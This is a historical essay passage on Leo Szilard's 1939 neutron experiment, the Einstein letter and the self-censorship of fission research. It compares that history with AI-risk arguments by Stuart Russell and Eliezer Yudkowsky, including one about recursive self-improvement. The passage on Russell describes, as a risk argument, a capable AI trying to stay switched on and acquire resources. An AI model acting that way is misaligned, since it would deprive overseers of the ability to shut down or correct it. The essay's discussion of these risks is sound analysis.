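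Szilard's calculations in early July looked promising. He wrote four letters in nine days to Fermi, who was in Michigan for the summer working on cosmic rays, and urged him to skip the detailed measurements and gather enough graphite and uranium to attempt a chain reaction. Fermi was unenthusiastic. He had done the calculation for a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite, and found that carbon would have to absorb extremely few neutrons. Szilard knew that separate lumps of uranium would do better, because neutrons could slow down in the graphite between them, away from the uranium-238. Because Fermi had worked out only the easiest case, Szilard concluded that he was not taking the matter seriously. That may be unfair, since the easiest case is a natural place to start. Pegram thought nothing useful could happen before the autumn.

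### Einstein's letter and the $6,000

Columbia had first approached the government in March, when Fermi described the work to naval officers. The meeting led the navy to offer the Carnegie Institution $1,500 for research on fission, although Szilard recalled that nothing came of it. The institution declined the money but agreed to do the work. In July a navy scientist told Szilard that there was almost no way the navy could fund his own experiments.

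Szilard and Wigner also worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to ask Albert Einstein, who knew the queen of the Belgians, to write to her. Einstein had not heard of the possibility of a chain reaction but grasped it at once. The plan changed when Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, offered to take a letter to President Roosevelt in person. Szilard drafted the letter, dated 2 August 1939, and Einstein signed it.

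The letter, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, was a fair statement of what Szilard knew. It describes a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as "almost certain" to be achievable soon, but extremely powerful bombs only as "conceivable—though much less certain".

War broke out in Europe before Sachs could see Roosevelt, and they did not meet until 11 October. Roosevelt appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. At its first meeting, on 21 October, the army's representative explained at length that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely remarked that in that case perhaps the army's budget could be cut. The officer told them they could have their $2,000 for graphite, which eventually became $6,000. Szilard had not planned to ask for money. He had wanted the government's approval so that he could raise funds privately, though a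 few days earlier Union Carbide had refused to lend him the graphite.

The money reached Columbia only in the spring of 1940. Szilard called it "an incredible fact" that between the end of June 1939 and that spring nobody in the United States was running an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In *America 1938 through November 1940* he made the same claim without the word "natural", which is too broad, because Dunning's group at Columbia was pursuing uranium-235. But work on the reactor had stopped. Fermi saw no reason to hurry before the graphite arrived.

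In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor from uranium and graphite, but asked the editor not to print it yet. Through Einstein, he let the government know that he would publish unless it took an interest. This led to another committee meeting in April. But in June, Briggs dissolved a new advisory group of scientists at its first meeting. Szilard, Fermi and Wigner were not American citizens of long standing, and Briggs feared a congressional investigation if money was wasted on their advice. Columbia finally received a contract for $40,000, and Szilard went on its payroll on 1 November.

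### The steps still missing, and a second attempt at secrecy

In March 1939 nobody had a usable quantity of uranium-235, and nobody knew of plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other.

In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both by then in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, not tons, so separating enough of it no longer looked hopeless. According to Badash and colleagues, their result encouraged the Americans and revived British research that had been close to ending. Bohr had still judged the effort required well, as the American bomb project eventually cost two billion dollars.

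In May 1940, Louis Turner at Princeton wrote to Szilard with the idea of using plutonium. When uranium-238 captures a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which turns into neptunium and then plutonium, both new elements. Turner predicted that plutonium would split as uranium-235 does. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium by ordinary methods because it is a different element, whereas uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically the same. Szilard and Fermi had thought of capture by uranium-238 only as a nuisance. Turner's idea meant that a reactor, which could not itself explode like a bomb, could produce the material for one.

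At Szilard's request Turner held back his paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported producing neptunium. They had not noticed its connection with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors, proposing that they send papers on fission to a committee of physicists, which would decide what to print. The editors agreed, and within weeks American physicists were censoring all their own work on fission without a government order. The scheme was much like the one in Weisskopf's telegram, but France was now falling, and Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium at Berkeley in December 1940, and according to a review in Inference, the details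 stayed out of print until after the war.

The most consequential withheld result may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Anderson and Fermi made it in the spring of 1940, using the new graphite, and found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. Fermi "really lost his temper", but this time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish.

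German physicists made their own measurement and reported in January 1941 that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, probably because their graphite contained impurities such as boron. They turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, because it could have changed the Germans' approach. His caution is appropriate, since a German reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb. He also notes that British and Soviet physicists neglected carbon, so the figure might have changed their approach too.

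Fermi's team produced the chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a reactor under the stands of a sports field at the University of Chicago. The reactor contained about 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, compared with the 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide that Szilard and Zinn had tested in March 1939. It also contained some 330 tonnes of graphite, and ran at about half a watt. Szilard later said that the graphite experiments would have produced a chain reaction very quickly if pure materials had arrived sooner. Officials caused part of the delay, but nobody had made graphite of the required purity commercially before. Much larger reactors at Hanford, Washington, then produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235 separated in huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

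## How Szilard's sentence was recorded and how Stuart Russell uses it

The sentence that Russell quotes is Szilard's later recollection of the night of the experiment, told when he already knew about Hiroshima. The world was headed for "trouble" in some versions, for "sorrow" in another, and for "grief" in the one that Russell uses.

### Trouble, sorrow and grief

In *America 1938 through November 1940*, drafted in 1960 for an autobiography that he never wrote, Szilard recalled that when he saw the neutrons, he "knew that the world was headed for trouble". His next thought was that he would have no more difficulty getting financial support, but he was "quite mistaken".

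*LIFE* magazine printed a longer version on 1 September 1961, which the Wikiquote page *Leó Szilárd* reproduces. In it, Szilard and Zinn only had to turn a switch, lean back and watch the screen of a television tube. Flashes would mean that people would release atomic energy within their lifetime. They saw the flashes, turned the equipment off after about five minutes and went home. Szilard said he knew that night that the world was "headed for trouble".

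The "sorrow" version is the same story except that they watch for ten minutes. Wikiquote credits this version to the *Boston University Graduate Journal* of 1968, four years after Szilard's death, so it probably first appeared somewhere else. Szilard had published a short article called *We Turned the Switch* in *The Nation* in December 1945. Its title suggests he was already telling the story then, perhaps in these words.

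The "grief" version is in *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts*, which Weart and Szilard's widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, edited in 1978. The US Department of Energy's biographical page, *Leo Szilard*, places it on page 55. In this version Szilard is slightly less certain, saying he had "very little doubt" about where the world was headed instead of saying he "knew".

The 1978 editors probably did not get the sentence from Szilard's tapes. In 1960, when he was seriously ill, his wife sometimes switched on a tape recorder in his sickroom while he gave interviews to visitors. Szilard's *Reminiscences* of 1968 are lightly edited transcripts of parts of these tapes. In them he says it took just one afternoon to see the neutrons, then goes on to Fermi's experiment without mentioning how he felt that night. The transcripts may be incomplete, however. In one, the typist could make out only a few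 disjointed words after Szilard began describing the beryllium block, and the account of the experiment is on added pages.

All the longer versions include the switch, the flashes and the walk home, so Szilard probably told the story many times and varied the ending. Some sources also connect the story to the wrong place or event. Wikiquote places the experiment at the University of Chicago, and Jewish Currents presents the "sorrow" version as a comment on the first nuclear chain reaction, which happened almost four years later.

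### How far to trust the recollection

The story of the switch leaves out the comparison that made the experiment work. The detector still recorded five pulses a minute when the cadmium shield kept thermal neutrons away from the uranium, so flashes alone would have proved nothing. Szilard and Zinn had to see that the rate was much higher without the shield. At their published rates, five minutes would have given about 25 pulses with the shield and 250 without it, so it is believable that a few minutes of watching convinced them.

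Szilard was less reliable about other details. He remembered borrowing $2,000 and then renting the radium, but the cheque is dated six days after the experiment. People often make this kind of mistake when recalling events from twenty years earlier, and it doesn't show that he invented his alarm, but it does mean that the sentence can't serve as a record of his exact thoughts.

The letters he wrote before he had seen any neutrons from uranium are better evidence. According to Weart, in the mid-1930s he warned the British government of a small but real chance of building explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The Department of Energy quotes him writing in January 1939 that the discovery of fission revived "all the hopes and fears" he had had in 1934 and 1935. He wrote to Joliot about bombs on 2 February.

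Edward Teller's memories are consistent with the letters. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that Szilard phoned from Union Station in Washington asking to be picked up, and then announced that fission was what he had been waiting for. Szilard remembered reacting with the words "H.G. Wells, here we come!" when he heard the news of fission in January.

Szilard was very probably alarmed on the night of 3 March, but he had been alarmed for weeks. The experiment removed one of his main reasons for doubt, though it did not show that a chain reaction would work. Weart describes the March results as "still far from proving" it. The "grief" Szilard had in mind did not depend on physics alone. He expected a world war whether or not uranium gave off neutrons, and in the 1960 draft he fears that Germany would get the bomb first and use it in that war.

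### Russell's argument

Russell used the sentence in *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), a short reply on Edge, a website where scientists and other writers discuss ideas. He was answering an article by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had called the fear of AI a myth. Russell opened with the "grief" version and wrote that on 3 March 1939 Szilard demonstrated "a neutron-induced uranium fission reaction". This is a mistake, since physicists already knew about fission. Szilard and Zinn demonstrated that it releases neutrons.

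Russell then went back to 1933 and discussed Rutherford's moonshine remark alongside Szilard's idea for a chain reaction, which he dated, following Rhodes, to the day after Rutherford's speech. He concluded that when an authority calls something impossible, the insight that makes it possible may sometimes come within "hours", rather than the centuries suggested by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had dismissed worries about dangerous AI.

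Russell did not think this history proved that AI would be a disaster, but he wrote that "there is no need for a proof", only for a convincing argument that the danger is a real possibility. His argument was that designers give AI systems objectives, but people find it very hard to write down everything they care about. In his view, a capable enough system will pursue the objective it has, and will try to stay switched on and acquire resources because both help it succeed. Russell compared the problem with containment, which fusion researchers treat as part of their job, and concluded hopefully that the world need not be headed for grief.

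In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell retold the story of Rutherford and Szilard and again put the interval at less than a day. He left both men out of a magazine article based on the book, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In the article, he argued against several kinds of dismissal, including a claim in a report by the AI100 project that superhuman robots are probably not "even possible". He objected that the report gave no evidence, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe by "betting against human ingenuity".

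He also replied to the view that superhuman AI is too far off to worry about. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, people would not wait until 2068 to start work, because they could not know in advance how long a solution would take. When to begin depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. This argument would hold even if Rutherford had been right.

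The article's nuclear comparisons are about reactors. Critics had accused people who worry about AI of being Luddites, and Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control the fission reaction. He also pointed out that accidents had kept nuclear power from fulfilling much of its promise. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the yearly rate just before Chernobyl. These comparisons support a different point, that ignoring a risk can destroy the benefits too.

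### Hours, weeks or years

The date Russell relies on is doubtful. The only month Szilard himself gave for the idea was October 1933. In the raw transcript of his tapes, filed with *England 1933*, he could say only that Rutherford's speech must have been in "August or September or October". The editors of the published text corrected this to September, which is right for the speech but makes Szilard's memory look firmer than it was. Scientific American's *Leo Szilard, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* reproduces Rhodes's passage, which describes the cool, humid weather on the morning of 12 September, but this description is not evidence that Szilard had the idea that day.

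A gap of a few weeks would support Russell's point nearly as well. A bigger problem is that "hours" measures the time from Rutherford's speech to Szilard's idea, whereas Rutherford was talking about a source of power. Szilard's idea needed an element that would sustain a chain reaction, and the ones he favoured, beryllium and indium, did not work. The experiment of March 1939 came five and a half years after the speech, the first reactor more than nine years after it, and the first bomb almost twelve.

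Szilard himself would give Russell a stronger example than Rutherford of expert opinion being no guide to what would happen within weeks. Szilard had thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium at almost the same moment, and seventy-two days after Szilard wrote the letter, he and Zinn saw the neutrons. The example is stronger because nobody disputes the dates of the letter and the experiment, and because the person who had given up was the inventor of the idea rather than a famous sceptic.

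It also shows that the surprise came from Hahn and Strassmann, who were not looking for a chain reaction. A survey of the people who were looking for one would therefore have given no warning.

The AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the slow part comes after the discovery, because turning AI methods into products and getting organisations to change how they work will take decades. The nuclear case partly supports them, since the bomb needed huge factories and two billion dollars. But a company can copy software cheaply and send it to millions of users at once, whereas every uranium separation plant has to be built. The Manhattan Project also shows that a government at war can finish the slow part in a few years.

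### How often experts are wrong

Even with the right dates, one failed dismissal is little evidence of how often dismissals fail. If experts declared a hundred technologies out of reach, people could tell the same story about one failed dismissal whether one of those technologies soon arrived or forty did. To estimate how much confidence an expert's "impossible" deserves, someone would have to collect the dismissals that were forgotten because they were correct.

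The history of nuclear energy also includes predictions that were too optimistic. The newspapers that annoyed Rutherford by promising boundless energy were wrong, and an investor who had backed Szilard's beryllium scheme in 1934 would have lost their money.

Russell's claim still holds, because he wrote only that the gap "may sometimes" be short, and one example is enough to show that. The example also shows that an expert's dismissal is not a guarantee, but it can't establish whether the chance of dangerous AI is one per cent or fifty. For that Russell needs his argument about objectives, which has to be justified without relying on what happened in 1933.

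Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Fermi as his example instead. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he wrote that three years before building the first reactor, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky argued that even people who are about to build something may not feel that it is close. Fermi illustrates this better than Rutherford, who never tried to build a reactor.

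Two details weaken the example. The figure comes from Szilard's taped story, in which Fermi's "ten per cent" was first of all about whether fission releases neutrons. And if someone gives an event a ten per cent chance and it happens, that does not show the estimate was foolish, because such events should happen one time in ten. Rabi told Fermi at the time that the mistake would be to ignore a chance of that size.

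Szilard made nearly the same argument himself in a 1935 letter to the head of physics at Oxford, which Weart quotes. He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. This is closer to Russell's message than the sentence about grief, and it was written down at the time. But the chain reactions Szilard had in mind in 1935 could not have worked, as his colleagues correctly said. He was right about the danger, but he didn't have a good reason to believe in it until years later.

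### A number to watch

Nuclear physicists in 1939 knew that the multiplication factor, k, had to reach 1, and they knew roughly which measurements would show whether it could. A count of pulses in one afternoon could therefore matter a great deal. AI researchers may lack comparable knowledge.

Yudkowsky proposed a similar quantity for AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Fermi's reactor of 1942 ran with a k of about 1.0006, and Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI system could improve itself and each improvement led on average to k further ones. With k below 1, the total number of improvements, counting the first, is

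1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The series adds up to 10 if k is 0.9, and to about 1,700 if k is 0.9994. If k is 1.0006, each round is slightly larger than the one before, and the total grows without limit. A small change in ability could therefore produce a very large change in results, and years of slow progress below the threshold of k = 1 would not show that progress would stay slow above it.

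Improvements to an AI system are harder to count than neutrons because they differ in size, while one neutron is much like another. The thousandth fission is no harder to cause than the first, but later improvements may be harder to find because researchers have already made the easy ones. Improvements also depend on computing power, experiments and people. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, k could start above 1 and then fall below it.

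Recent figures from AI companies don't settle the matter. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is steep, but a share of the work is not a multiplication factor. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly, the rest took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

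Google DeepMind made a more relevant measurement, of the speed of its own AI progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The next month, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, had said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are compatible, because AI can help a great deal without making each generation arrive faster than the last, but neither gives a value for k.

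AI has no equivalent of k, the neutron multiplication factor, which weakens the comparison with March 1939 but is not reassuring. Rutherford had no k in 1933 either, because he did not know of a reaction it would apply to. Once physicists knew what to measure, they still argued for more than three years about whether k could exceed 1 in ordinary uranium. If AI has a threshold, researchers may be able to define it only shortly before they reach it, or afterwards.

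### What to do with a warning

In *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asked the more practical question of whether early efforts can help reduce the danger from a technology that does not yet exist. She examined Szilard's secret patent and his campaign against publication as a case of such an effort. Her question matters to people who work on AI risks years in advance.

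Szilard's early start helped, though not quite as he had planned. His patent described no workable reactor, so keeping it secret protected little. But while looking for a chain reaction in 1934, he found the photoneutron source that made the 1939 experiment possible. He had also already thought about whom to warn by the time Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission, while others needed weeks to take the danger seriously.

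Szilard was also willing to be wrong in public. He thought that most scientists feared looking foolish above all, and he admired Einstein for agreeing to give a warning that might have proved false. Russell asks AI researchers for much the same willingness when he tells them to take responsibility for the risks and work on them.

But Russell's comparison leaves out an effect of Szilard's warning. Because he feared a German bomb, Szilard pressed the American government to support the research that led to an American one. Germany never built a working reactor. Someone who believes a dangerous technology is close may decide to make it safe, keep it secret or build it before an enemy does. In less than a year, Szilard went from trying to keep the research secret to trying to get the bomb built before Germany could build one.
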